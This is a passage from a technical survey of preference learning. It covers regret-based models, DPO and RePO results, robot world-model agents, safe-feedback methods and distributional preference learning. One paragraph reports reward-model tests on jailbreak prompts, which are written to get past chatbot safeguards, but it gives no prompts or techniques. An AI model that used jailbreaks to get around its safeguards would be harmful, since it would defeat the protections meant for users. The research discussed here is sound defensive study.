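Knox and colleagues suggest that the developers of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow were already applying the regret model without knowing it. They treated each response as a complete task and trained the language model to produce the highest-scoring response, without adding the scores of later responses. In reinforcement learning terms, they set the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count, to zero.

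Choosing the response with the highest score, without looking ahead, is hard to justify in a conversation if the score is a reward. When someone asks how much tax they owe, the best reply may be to ask which country they live in. The value of that question comes entirely from the next turn, so its immediate reward could be low. But an annotator who judges responses by regret would already take the next turn into account. The score would then be an optimal advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring response would be right without looking ahead. Developers could keep the same code and would only need to reinterpret the score it learns.

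The regret interpretation explains an otherwise odd choice, but it is difficult to test. Both interpretations lead to the same code and therefore the same chatbot, so benchmark results cannot show which is right. Evidence would have to come from annotators, for example whether they choose a clarifying question more often when the later conversation would go well. The earlier finding that regret fits human choices better came from a simple grid game, and people who rate chatbot replies may not look that far ahead.

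Regret and partial return predict the same preferences for a single exchange if the task ends after the response. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V\* at the prompt is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the reward.

The distinction matters in practice when developers add up scores over several turns. If the scores are advantages plus an unknown constant, a chatbot trained on their sum could learn to prolong conversations or cut them short for reasons no annotator had in mind. Knox and colleagues found that learned scores frequently bias agents towards or against ending a task, even with absorbing states included. They end by warning that this bias is particularly important because developers rely on RLHF to make chatbots safe.

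### Writing regret as the policy's own probabilities

If greedy action on optimal advantage is enough, a learner can skip the advantage function and learn the policy itself. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derive a way to do this from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. In situation s, it chooses the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise the average of

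Q\*(s, a) − α log π(a|s)

where α sets the size of the bonus. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/α). To make the probabilities add up to one, divide by the sum of these terms over all actions. In this setting that sum equals exp(V\*(s)/α), so

π\*(a|s) = exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/α) = exp(A\*(s, a)/α)

Taking logarithms gives

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

With α = 1, an action to which the optimal policy assigns probability 0.5 has an advantage of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.1 has an advantage of about −2.30. Even the best action usually has an advantage a little below zero, because the policy also assigns some probability to other actions.

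Hejna and colleagues substitute this expression into the regret preference model. Leaving out discounting, the probability of an answer becomes

Pr(first preferred) = logistic(α × sum of log π over the first − α × sum of log π over the second)

Suppose a policy gives the two actions in one stretch probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in another 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.2 and 0.05. With α = 1, the formula predicts that a person will prefer the first stretch with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 0.8. Training uses ordinary supervised learning to adjust the policy so that the observed answers become more probable, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

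It also removes the constant that caused trouble for the delivery robot. The learner can't add the same amount to every log-probability, because the probabilities would then no longer sum to one.

Hejna and colleagues prove that, given unlimited answers from people who follow the regret model, the method finds the optimal policy for the user's hidden reward. They also prove that with any amount of data, it learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function. This second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the proof takes α log π as the reward, and any policy is optimal for the reward built from it this way. The guarantee rules out incoherent advantage functions, but it doesn't show that the policy is close to what the user wants.

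With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected stretch less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

The experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks. The researchers recorded behaviour from policies that succeeded about half the time, cut it into 64-step segments, and labelled comparisons between segments using regret estimates from a fully trained agent. The main baseline learned a reward from the same comparisons and then applied reinforcement learning. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, the new method did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images as input, the new method and the baseline did about equally well on most tasks. In the image tests, the new method had 2.1 million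 parameters, compared with 9.6 million for the baseline, and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

The method had mixed results when it learned from real people's answers. On a simulated hopping robot, it scored 109.1 against 88.6 for the reward-learning alternative, but on a walking robot it scored 48.3 against 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking data fit the regret model poorly because a single person had labelled them using rules planned in advance. That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the method depends heavily on how its annotators work.

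They did not test language models, but they show that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to fine-tune these models, is a special case of their method. In DPO, each stretch is a single response, both responses start from the same prompt, and the formula compares the policy with a reference model, normally the language model before fine-tuning. Researchers still build on the original version for control tasks. For example, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on its regret model and loss to learn safe behaviour from recorded data.

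### Counting what the source model would do next

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret directly to language models. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), defines the regret of a step as

V\*(context) − Q^μ(context, step)

Like the earlier work, RePO measures regret against optimal behaviour from the same context, but it values the step taken differently. Contrastive Preference Learning assumes that the agent acts optimally after the step, while RePO assumes that the agent continues as the model that wrote the text (μ) would. Under RePO, a correct first line in a maths solution therefore has more regret if it came from a weak model that will probably go wrong later. Kim and colleagues argue that people judge unfinished reasoning this way, by imagining how it will continue and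 what the writer could have done instead.

In practice, RePO gives each token this score, which is an estimate of negative regret:

α × (log(π/π_ref) + average of log(π/μ) over all later tokens)

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference model. The first part is DPO's score. The second part lowers the score when π would be unlikely to continue as the source model did. RePO adds up the token scores of each response and puts the difference between the totals into the logistic formula. When the source model's probabilities are unknown, the variant RePO_det sets them all to 1, so log μ drops out.

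A calculation from this formula suggests a simpler account of the second part, in which RePO is close to DPO with extra weight on the end of the response, where a maths solution states its answer. Since μ is fixed during training, log μ only adds a constant to each pair's score. It affects how strongly a pair changes the policy, but not the relative weight of its tokens. The average over later tokens does change the relative weights, because a late token appears in the averages of all the tokens before it. In a 100-token response, the first token has a total weight of 1, the fiftieth about 1.7 and the last about 6.2.

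### The gains over other methods

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used about 16,000 pairs of responses for general chat and more than 60,000 pairs of solutions for maths, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The table compares RePO with DPO and with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from responses labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response, and AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length. GSM8K and MATH measure the percentage of maths problems solved.

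| Model and test | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO_det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 23.90 | 34.73 | 36.61 | 34.95 |
| 1.7B, Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| 1.7B, GSM8K | 77.33 | 79.68 | 80.52 | 80.74 |
| 1.7B, MATH | 53.44 | 54.42 | 54.50 | 54.84 |
| 4B, AlpacaEval 2 | 32.89 | 52.31 | 55.08 | 51.66 |
| 4B, Arena-Hard | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| 4B, GSM8K | 87.87 | 90.83 | 90.60 | 91.05 |
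| 4B, MATH | 56.66 | 67.38 | 65.54 | 65.72 |

RePO beats DPO in every row, often by a lot, but it beats KTO in only half of them. Kim and colleagues write that RePO "consistently outperforms" existing methods, which the KTO results contradict. They also evaluated the maths models five times with randomly sampled answers, and KTO led on MATH at both model sizes, by 66.69 to 63.82 for the larger model, with standard deviations below half a point. KTO doesn't model regret, so a large gain over DPO is not in itself evidence that modelling regret helps.

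The maths comparison with DPO also favours RePO because Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for the two versions of RePO, and ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. DPO might have done better with the same tuning. The chat comparison is fairer because every method used the same learning rate, and the gap between RePO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is large at both sizes.

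RePO_det also worked on models from another family. Trained on solutions by a Qwen model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.02 to 62.17 on GSM8K. DPO reached 44.50 and KTO reached 61.56. The instruction-tuned version rose from 42.22 to 46.46 on MATH but fell from 81.96 to 80.44 on GSM8K.

None of this tests the claim about human judgement, because GPT-5-mini scored the chat responses and a program checked the maths answers. The responses were also complete, so a judge did not have to imagine how they would continue. Regret measured against optimal behaviour would have predicted the same choices as reward, as it does for any single exchange.

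### What the masking test shows

Kim and colleagues also claim that RePO has a built-in preference for finished solutions over unfinished ones, which DPO has to learn from examples. To test this, they took correct solutions, cut off the last 16 to 80 tokens, and added about 30,000 pairs that ranked the full solution above the shortened one. On GSM8K, DPO improved from 72.55 to 77.71 with the smaller model and from 85.22 to 88.63 with the larger one. RePO hardly changed, moving from 80.52 to 80.29 and from 90.60 to 90.98.

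The result fits their explanation, but the weighting of late tokens could also explain it. A full solution and its shortened copy differ only at the end, so the extra pairs train DPO to favour the closing tokens of correct solutions. RePO already gives those tokens more weight. Adding the same weights to DPO, without any reference to regret, could separate the two explanations.

DPO's starting scores are also lower here than in the main comparison, where the same two models scored 77.33 and 87.87 on GSM8K. Compared with those scores, the extra pairs add only 0.38 and 0.76 points. Kim and colleagues don't explain why the starting scores differ, so the size of DPO's improvement is uncertain.

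### What disappears with the regret model

These methods save a stage of training, but they merge f and g, which the power-grid program kept separate. If that program rejected a plan, the designer could check whether the cause was a prediction of high costs or a wrong estimate of how much cost mattered. A policy gives the plan a low probability in either case. Its log-probabilities can still serve as scores, since α log π estimates the optimal advantage, but they don't show whether the error is in the predicted costs or in the importance given to them.

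The probabilities don't measure uncertainty about the goal either. If a policy is equally likely to give either of two responses, people may like them equally, or the training data may contain nothing relevant. The variance of a Gaussian process would distinguish these cases. When data is limited, the range of policies that fit the answers equally well would provide similar information, but ordinary training returns only one of them. Developers could train several policies and see where they differ, though this would take more compute.

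Optimal advantage also depends on how the world works, so it can become wrong even when the user's goal hasn't changed. If the delivery robot has learned that a bridge is the fastest route and the bridge then closes, a robot with separate models only has to correct f, because late parcels are still just as bad. A policy trained on comparisons still favours the bridge, and may need new comparisons before it stops. Knox and colleagues give this kind of change as a reason to want a true reward function, but they also note that the known way to learn one from regret-based answers requires re-approximating the optimal advantage each time the reward estimate changes, which is difficult for a task as complex as language.

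A language model loses little here when it writes a single response, because adding a token always extends the text in the same way. It loses more when it uses software tools or holds long conversations, because the same action can produce different results after a tool is updated or a new group of users arrives.

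## Learning a goal and the dynamics of an environment together

The power-grid program chose a plan, received ratings for it and started afresh with the next one. A robot opening a microwave chooses hundreds of actions in a row, so its outcome model has to capture the dynamics of the environment, meaning how each action changes the current state. To look more than one step ahead, the robot has to base each prediction on the previous one, and small errors accumulate. These errors also affect what it learns about the goal, because a person can only judge behaviour that the robot has carried out or simulated.

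### A robot trained on preference regret

In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026) built an agent with two internal states. The world state summarises the robot's camera and sensor readings, and the agent predicts the next world state from the current one and its action. The preference state represents where the robot would be if the attempt were going well. The agent predicts this state from the previous preference state and the goal, without using the action. Both predictions also use a shared memory of what has happened so far.

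Training updates the preference state only on steps from successful attempts, which can be one of five expert demonstrations or one of the agent's own attempts. A marker identifies these steps, and on each one training pulls the preference state towards the world state. The preference state gradually becomes a forecast of what comes next in a successful attempt. Several routes can lead to the same goal, so the agent makes several forecasts and combines them with weights that depend on the goal.

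To improve its policy, the agent imagines future steps and predicts two rewards for each. One, r_world, is for the state it expects its own actions to produce, and the other, r_pref, is for the preference state. Nguyen and colleagues call the difference the preference regret, and the agent learns to maximise

R = r_world − (r_pref − r_world) + α × (uncertainty about the world state)

where α is only about 0.0003. If the agent expects 0.2 from its own path and 0.9 from the preferred one, the regret is 0.7 and R is about −0.5. If it expects 0.9 from both, R is about 0.9. Li and colleagues' regret can't fall below zero, but this one can. An agent that expects 1.0 where the preferred path offers 0.6 gets about 1.4, which rewards it for improving on a clumsy demonstration.

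Apart from the small bonus, the formula simplifies to 2r_world − r_pref. The agent's actions can affect r_pref only through the shared memory. If they had no effect on r_pref, subtracting it would lower every plan's score equally and wouldn't change which plan was best. The regret term would then do little more than double the weight on the predicted reward. The preference state may help more as an input to the policy, which uses it as a forecast of where the robot should be heading when choosing each action.

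The agent in this system learns from demonstrations and from a reward for completing the task, without anyone comparing its attempts. The developer therefore still needs a way to detect success. The preference state also picks up whatever successful attempts have in common. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately recorded demonstrations in which the robot arm shook before picking up a block. An agent that learns only from success has no direct way to find out that the shaking was unwelcome, but a person comparing two attempts could tell it that.

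### How the robot performed

The simulated tests covered 32 tasks, such as pulling a handle or sliding a plate. Every method had five demonstrations and a million steps of practice, with four runs per task. To make the demonstrations harder to copy, Nguyen and colleagues added noise to the robot's actions in the kitchen tasks and changed the goal in each episode of the other tasks.

The table gives success rates over the last 100 episodes. DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains inside it, while PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method without one. Both received an extra incentive to imitate the expert. The last method uses only imitation, but trains on its own successes as well as the expert's. The bottom row gives averages over all 32 tasks, which Nguyen and colleagues do not report.

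| Task | Preference regret | DreamerV3 | PPO | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen light switch | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Open a drawer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Pull a handle from the side | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slide a plate | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Soccer | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Insert a peg | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

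DreamerV3 and the new agent both succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on 12 tasks. DreamerV3's average is much lower mainly because its success rate rounded to zero on 11 other tasks. Averages over four runs can also hide complete failures. The new agent scored 0.75 ± 0.43 on the kitchen microwave, which is what three perfect runs and one total failure would give.

The lead is large, but it is hard to attribute to preference regret. Nguyen and colleagues compared whole agents and did not report results for their agent with only the regret term removed. DreamerV3, the closest competitor, lacks both the preference state and the regret term.

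The gains on real robots were smaller. After 125 practice episodes, the agent picked up a block in 89 per cent of attempts, compared with 81 per cent for DreamerV3. On a reaching task, its success rate was 34 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for PPO. The standard deviation was 11 points for each, so four trials are too few to show which is better.

The agent draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Its preferences are a probability distribution, which designers often write by hand. In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025), for example, the distribution is a bell curve around a given goal observation, and its width determines how the robot balances reaching the goal against seeking information. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that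 researchers have largely overlooked how to specify this distribution, and compares four versions in a simple grid world. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the preference state from successful behaviour.

### Sampling a world and a goal

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues had already combined unknown dynamics with pairwise comparisons in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agent keeps one posterior over the dynamics and another over the user's utility. It samples a model of the dynamics and a utility function, then runs the policy that would be best if both were correct. It then samples a fresh pair and runs a second policy. The user says which run they prefer, and the agent updates both posteriors. The samples, and therefore the agent's behaviour, vary widely at first and less as it learns.

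Each answer only tells the agent which of two long runs the user prefers, so the agent has to infer which actions explain the preference. It counts how often each action occurs in each state in each run, subtracts one run's counts from the other's, and fits a linear regression that predicts the user's answers from the differences. Suppose one run crosses mud three times and pavement five times, while another crosses mud once and pavement seven times. If the user prefers the second, the agent has evidence that pavement is better than mud, but it learns nothing about actions that occur equally often in both runs.

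Novoseller and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which here means the total utility the agent loses while learning, compared with acting optimally throughout. With S states, A actions and T steps, it eventually grows no faster than

S√(2AT log A)

with high probability. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, a utility that is the sum of the utilities of the individual steps, and a known limit on their size. It also assumes that the probability of preferring a run rises in a straight line with its advantage in utility, instead of following the logistic curve.

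The limit is useful mainly in the long run. For six states and two actions, it is about 10√T after T steps. Under the straight-line model, one run can be at most half a unit worse than another, because otherwise the probability would exceed one. With 50-step runs, 10√T therefore falls below the worst possible total loss only after about a million steps, or 10,000 comparisons.

In the experiments, the agent needed much less experience than that suggests. Simulated users answered by comparing total rewards, with varying amounts of noise. The agent clearly beat an earlier preference-based method on a six-state river, random ten-state environments and a task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. It was competitive with a version that saw the numerical rewards.

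*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to developers who already have old comparisons and care only about the final policy. The old data shape both posteriors before the agent starts acting. The upper bound on the final policy's shortfall falls roughly as 1/√K over K new comparisons, and is lower if the old data already point to a nearly optimal policy. The preference model allows for a rater's mistakes about the goal as well as careless answers. The analysis still assumes a finite number of states.

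### Judging behaviour that never happened

Both of these methods carry out a behaviour before asking about it, so the agent may have to drive into a post to learn that the user objects. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It asks about imagined behaviour instead. ReQueST first uses recorded experience to learn a generative model that can produce plausible stretches of behaviour. The user then labels each step of an imagined stretch as good, unsafe or neutral. This means ReQueST doesn't use comparisons either, although Reddy and colleagues note that it could.

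To create a question, the program searches for the stretch τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p is the probability that the generative model gives to the stretch of behaviour, and J measures how useful it would be to ask the user about it. The program uses four versions of J in turn, which favour behaviour that several copies of the reward model disagree about, behaviour they rate highly, behaviour they rate poorly, and behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled. Asking about highly rated behaviour lets the user correct ratings that are too high before the agent acts on them.

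In a navigation experiment with simulated users, agents trained in the corner of a square farthest from a trap and were then tested in the corner nearest to it. Methods that collected feedback only on behaviour carried out during training rarely encountered the trap and identified no unsafe states, and their agents got caught in it 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

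The best λ depended on the task. Lowering λ lets the program ask about situations that are less realistic according to the generative model. The navigation task needed λ = 0, because a realistic path from the training corner would rarely reach the trap. In a car-racing game, the program did best when it asked only about stretches of driving that the learned dynamics could produce. Training and test drives looked alike there, and users can find unrealistic images hard to judge.

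Asking about imagined behaviour reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the generative model still needs training data. Reddy and colleagues collected this data using random actions, which can lead to unsafe states. They suggest safe demonstrations and records of past failures as alternatives. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used ReQueST to train an agent to collect objects in a 3D environment, with all the data coming from human contractors. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning.

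### Playing inside the learned simulator

ReQueST takes a long time to create its questions. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) found that one 50-step stretch of car racing took more than three minutes to compute. Getting a model that scored well and spent few steps on the grass required 75 stretches, so the user waited about four hours. They also tried having the user drive inside the learned simulator instead, sometimes onto the grass on purpose. Ten short games took about five minutes and produced more varied examples. With the same kind of labels as ReQueST, the resulting car also scored higher, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.06).

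The full method, DROPJ, replaces these labels with comparisons and reasons. The user watches two clips from the games, says whether each is safe, and picks the better one if both are. If exactly one clip is unsafe, the reward model's target probability for preferring the safe clip is 1. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is 0.75. Under the logistic formula, 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 in total reward, while a target of 1 keeps pushing the gap wider. Comparisons alone leave the size of these gaps largely undetermined, but in DROPJ the designer sets the sizes and the user's reason determines which one applies.

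After 500 comparisons, which took about an hour, DROPJ drove on the grass significantly less than a version trained on choices alone (p = 0.004). It also drove more cautiously and scored significantly lower than a version that let users answer "no preference" (p = 0.006). The tests covered only ten drives per method, and one person gave the original set of answers.

### How each model misleads the other

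Suppose an agent predicts that a plan will lead to outcome ŷ, but it actually leads to y. With g as the user's true regret and ĝ as the learned version, the error in the plan's predicted regret is

ĝ(ŷ) − g(y) = [ĝ(ŷ) − g(ŷ)] + [g(ŷ) − g(y)]

The left bracket is the regret model's error on the imagined outcome, ŷ. The right bracket is the effect of the wrong prediction, measured by the true goal. Asking more questions about imagined outcomes can shrink only the left bracket. If ŷ never happens, those answers may be useless, and the regret model may remain untested on the actual outcome, y.

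*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze. The agent imagines a seven-step route along the corridors and a three-step route through a wall, because its world model has not learned that walls are solid. A user who judges only progress towards the goal may prefer the shorter route. This answer accurately reflects that criterion, and the regret model correctly learns from it that shorter is better. But the agent then plans to walk through the wall. If it keeps asking the user about the routes that look best, its later questions will also be about routes through walls.

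Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead ask which route is more realistic. They keep the logistic formula but score each route by the log-probability that the dynamics model gives it, so the answers correct the dynamics rather than the goal. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent when the questions focused on places where the model was uncertain, and to 93.2 per cent when the places were chosen at random. If errors were independent and evenly spread, the focused questions would raise the chance of predicting all seven steps of a route correctly from about 40 to 82 per cent.

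A program that knew the true dynamics gave all of these answers. The tests measured prediction accuracy and uncertainty, not whether an agent stopped planning through walls. Learning dynamics from scratch also takes a very large number of comparisons. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed around a million to match a model trained on a thousand observed moves. Comparisons make more sense for repairing a model that is already mostly right.

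Errors in the learned goal can also keep the predictive model from improving. Suppose the delivery robot concludes from one mistaken answer that its user dislikes deliveries through a certain alley. The robot stops going there, so its predictions about the alley don't improve, and it may not find out that the route has become much faster. It then has no good alley deliveries to show the user, and no reason to ask the question that would correct the original mistake.

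Novoseller and colleagues prove that their posterior sampling agent can't neglect any state forever, because its belief about that state's utility stays uncertain. It eventually samples a utility high enough to make visiting the state look worthwhile, and the visit also provides data about the dynamics. Their proof that the agent learns the dynamics therefore depends on the agent's uncertainty about the goal.

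Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, encourage exploration more directly. Their agent learns its dynamics and reward models from scratch while acting, and scores each step of an imagined path as

predicted reward + λ_r × reward uncertainty + λ_d × dynamics uncertainty

Nabail and colleagues add an estimate of what happens after the path ends, with its own bonus for uncertainty. They report that in simulated robot tasks with artificial preferences, their method succeeded earlier on most tasks than methods without such bonuses. They also say that using all the uncertainties works better than using only one.

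Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear benefit from seeking information about outcomes in their design problems. The difference may come from how the agents get their data. A grid simulator returns the outcome of any plan the program chooses, but a robot has to reach a place before it can learn what happens there. A bonus for uncertainty about the dynamics can make the trip worthwhile, but it can also send the robot somewhere dangerous or irrelevant to what the user wants.

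Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing experiments give some idea of how much each kind of error harms performance. They cut the recorded drives used to train the world model from 600 to 25. The model could then barely reproduce a turn, but the car still drove fairly well, and DROPJ lost less performance than the version without reasons. With ten drives, the car managed only trivial driving. In a separate test, they corrupted answers about pairs in which at least one clip was unsafe. DROPJ was somewhat robust to up to 10 per cent wrong answers, but broke down beyond 15 per cent.

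These percentages measure different things, so they can't show that goal errors are worse in general. The car may have tolerated a poor simulator because it carried out only the first few actions of each plan before planning again from a new camera image, which stopped its prediction errors from building up over the whole drive. But a new image doesn't correct a regret model that has learned to treat grass as safe.

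## Hidden variables between a person's goal and their answers

The probit and logistic formulas go straight from a person's goal to their answer, with only random error in between. Real answers also depend on things the learner usually doesn't record, such as who is answering, what they know about the options, how carefully they compare them, and whether they approve of their own impulses. A hierarchical latent preference model treats these influences as unobserved variables. If z is one of them, the probability of an answer is an average over its possible values:

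Pr(first preferred) = sum over z of Pr(z) × Pr(first preferred | g, z)

The model is hierarchical because z has its own distribution, for example across a population or from day to day. The learner has to estimate that distribution as well as g, often from the same answers.

### How pooling hides a large regret

Suppose a town has to choose between grid plans A and B. For 60 per cent of residents, A has a regret of 0 and B a regret of 1. For the other 40 per cent, A has a regret of 10 and B a regret of 0. Mean regret is 4 for A and 0.6 for B, so B is better on average. But if residents never make mistakes, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. A single logistic model trained on the pooled answers estimates A's regret to be about 0.4 lower than B's, although A's mean regret is 3.4 higher.

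Mistakes would make the answers more informative. If residents follow the logistic formula, members of the majority pick A only 73 per cent of the time, because they barely care, while the minority almost never picks it. A wins 44 per cent of comparisons, so the pooled answers favour B. But people who already pick B practically every time can't pick it more often, so raising the minority's regret from 10 to 1,000 would leave the answers unchanged. With a majority of 70 per cent, A would win 51 per cent of comparisons however badly the minority fared.

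*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the learned model. In its example, a company asks users of its college-admissions chatbot whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need on how to afford college.

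Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard logistic method, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, on average. Suppose the town adds a plan C. The majority ranks the plans A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A still beats B 60 per cent of the time, but B now has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.6, because everyone prefers it to C. The learned ranking now puts B above A, though nobody has changed their mind about either. The majority could put A back on top by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 0.4. The researchers warn that annotators can have the same incentive to misreport.

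Ordinary regression would converge on the mean utility of each option if people gave numerical scores instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the ranking by mean utility from comparisons alone. Comparisons give the right ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, but this condition fails when income affects the value of Pell Grant advice far more than that of most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat mean utility as an ideal, since it could let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

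### Learning how widely people differ

Distributional preference learning gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the model learns a mean and a variance for each option and puts them into the probit formula. The variance represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so unlike uncertainty from a small sample, it doesn't vanish with more data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also compute r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the options.

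They tested this on pairs of chatbot conversations, half of which annotators had judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model was not given the criterion used for each pair. Its r² was 0.89 when trained only on the helpfulness answers and 0.77 when trained only on the harmlessness answers, but 0.53 when trained on both. The drop correctly indicated that something was missing from the combined data.

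The wider distribution also allows a cautious rule, which ranks each response by a score near the bottom of its range. The researchers tested this rule on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. A version of the new method that learns a probability for each of several possible scores did so 32.1 per cent of the time without the cautious rule and 13.4 per cent with it. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. These figures are for the reward models, not for chatbots trained with them.

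Like the gaps learned from one person's comparisons, these means and standard deviations have no fixed scale, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows. Multiplying them all by the same number wouldn't reorder the responses or change r². But people compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ between prompts. A larger variance on one prompt than on another therefore might not mean more disagreement.

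To fix this, Fang and colleagues ask whether each response clears two fixed thresholds, say at 0 and 1 on the utility scale. If a response clears the lower threshold for 84 per cent of people and the higher one for 50 per cent, the bell curve must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the lower threshold for only 69 per cent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets with divided answers. The datasets lacked suitable labels, so the team generated labels with other reward models and language-model judges, whose scores may not vary as people's opinions do.

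### Learning who is answering

A range of scores doesn't show what any particular person wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the hidden variable z to summarise an individual's tastes. One neural network takes several answers from the same person and returns a probability distribution over z. A second takes a value of z and an outcome, and returns a reward. Training makes the recorded answers more probable, but penalises moving each person's distribution too far from a common starting point. The agent then infers z for a new user from their answers to a few questions, and acts on it. It can also choose the questions that would reveal most about that user. In tests on language data with conflicting preferences, the method outperformed existing ones, including distributional preference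 learning, by 10 to 25 per cent.

A few answers would show which of the town's two groups a resident belongs to. That would be enough if every resident could have their own plan, but the town can build only one, and even error-free answers don't show that the minority has ten times as much at stake. Poddar and colleagues found that rewards learned from comparisons can have very different scales for different users, which makes training harder, so they bring the rewards into a common range. If that range gave both groups a gap of 1 between the plans, mean regret would be 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and A would win again, this time because of a step meant to help training.

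The method also needs to know which answers came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out this requirement and tries to personalise behaviour without it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) assumes that all users share the same underlying features and differ only in how they weigh them, and analyses when these differences help a learner find the best option for each user.

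### Telling a lasting split from wavering

A 50–50 split between two options has at least three explanations. Half the people may firmly prefer each option, everyone may waver, or people may have no preference but pick one because the form forces them to. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many answers the learner collects. Each case calls for a different response, so a developer might personalise the system for a firm split, average out the noise if people waver, and ask a better question if nobody has a preference.

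Asking each person twice shows whether the split is firm. In the town, two randomly chosen residents disagree 48 per cent of the time. If the split is firm, each resident gives the same answer both times. If everyone has the same 60 per cent chance of picking A on each occasion, one resident's two answers also differ 48 per cent of the time. The difference between how often two residents disagree and how often one resident's answers differ measures how much of the split is lasting. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference.

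Both measurements have practical problems. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their underlying tendency is fixed, but someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make a wavering person look certain. The guarantees also require a lot of data. For the values in Saravanan and colleagues' simulation, their formula requires about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single answers to be 95 per cent sure of classifying one question correctly. The simulation needed only 512 single answers and at most 64 repeated pairs per question, but it used artificial data that matched the theory. Even a perfect measurement of the split could not distinguish a minority whose regret was 10 from one whose regret was 0.1.

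### A person who is still learning

People's answers may also change over time because they are still learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many film genres before settling on thrillers. A recommendation system that treats their early choices as informed will misjudge their taste. In the paper's model, a learner chooses actions and receives rewards, while a predictor sees only the actions and has to infer the rewards.

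The first model is a no-regret learner, meaning its average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. The predictor can then find good actions by copying the learner's last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's.

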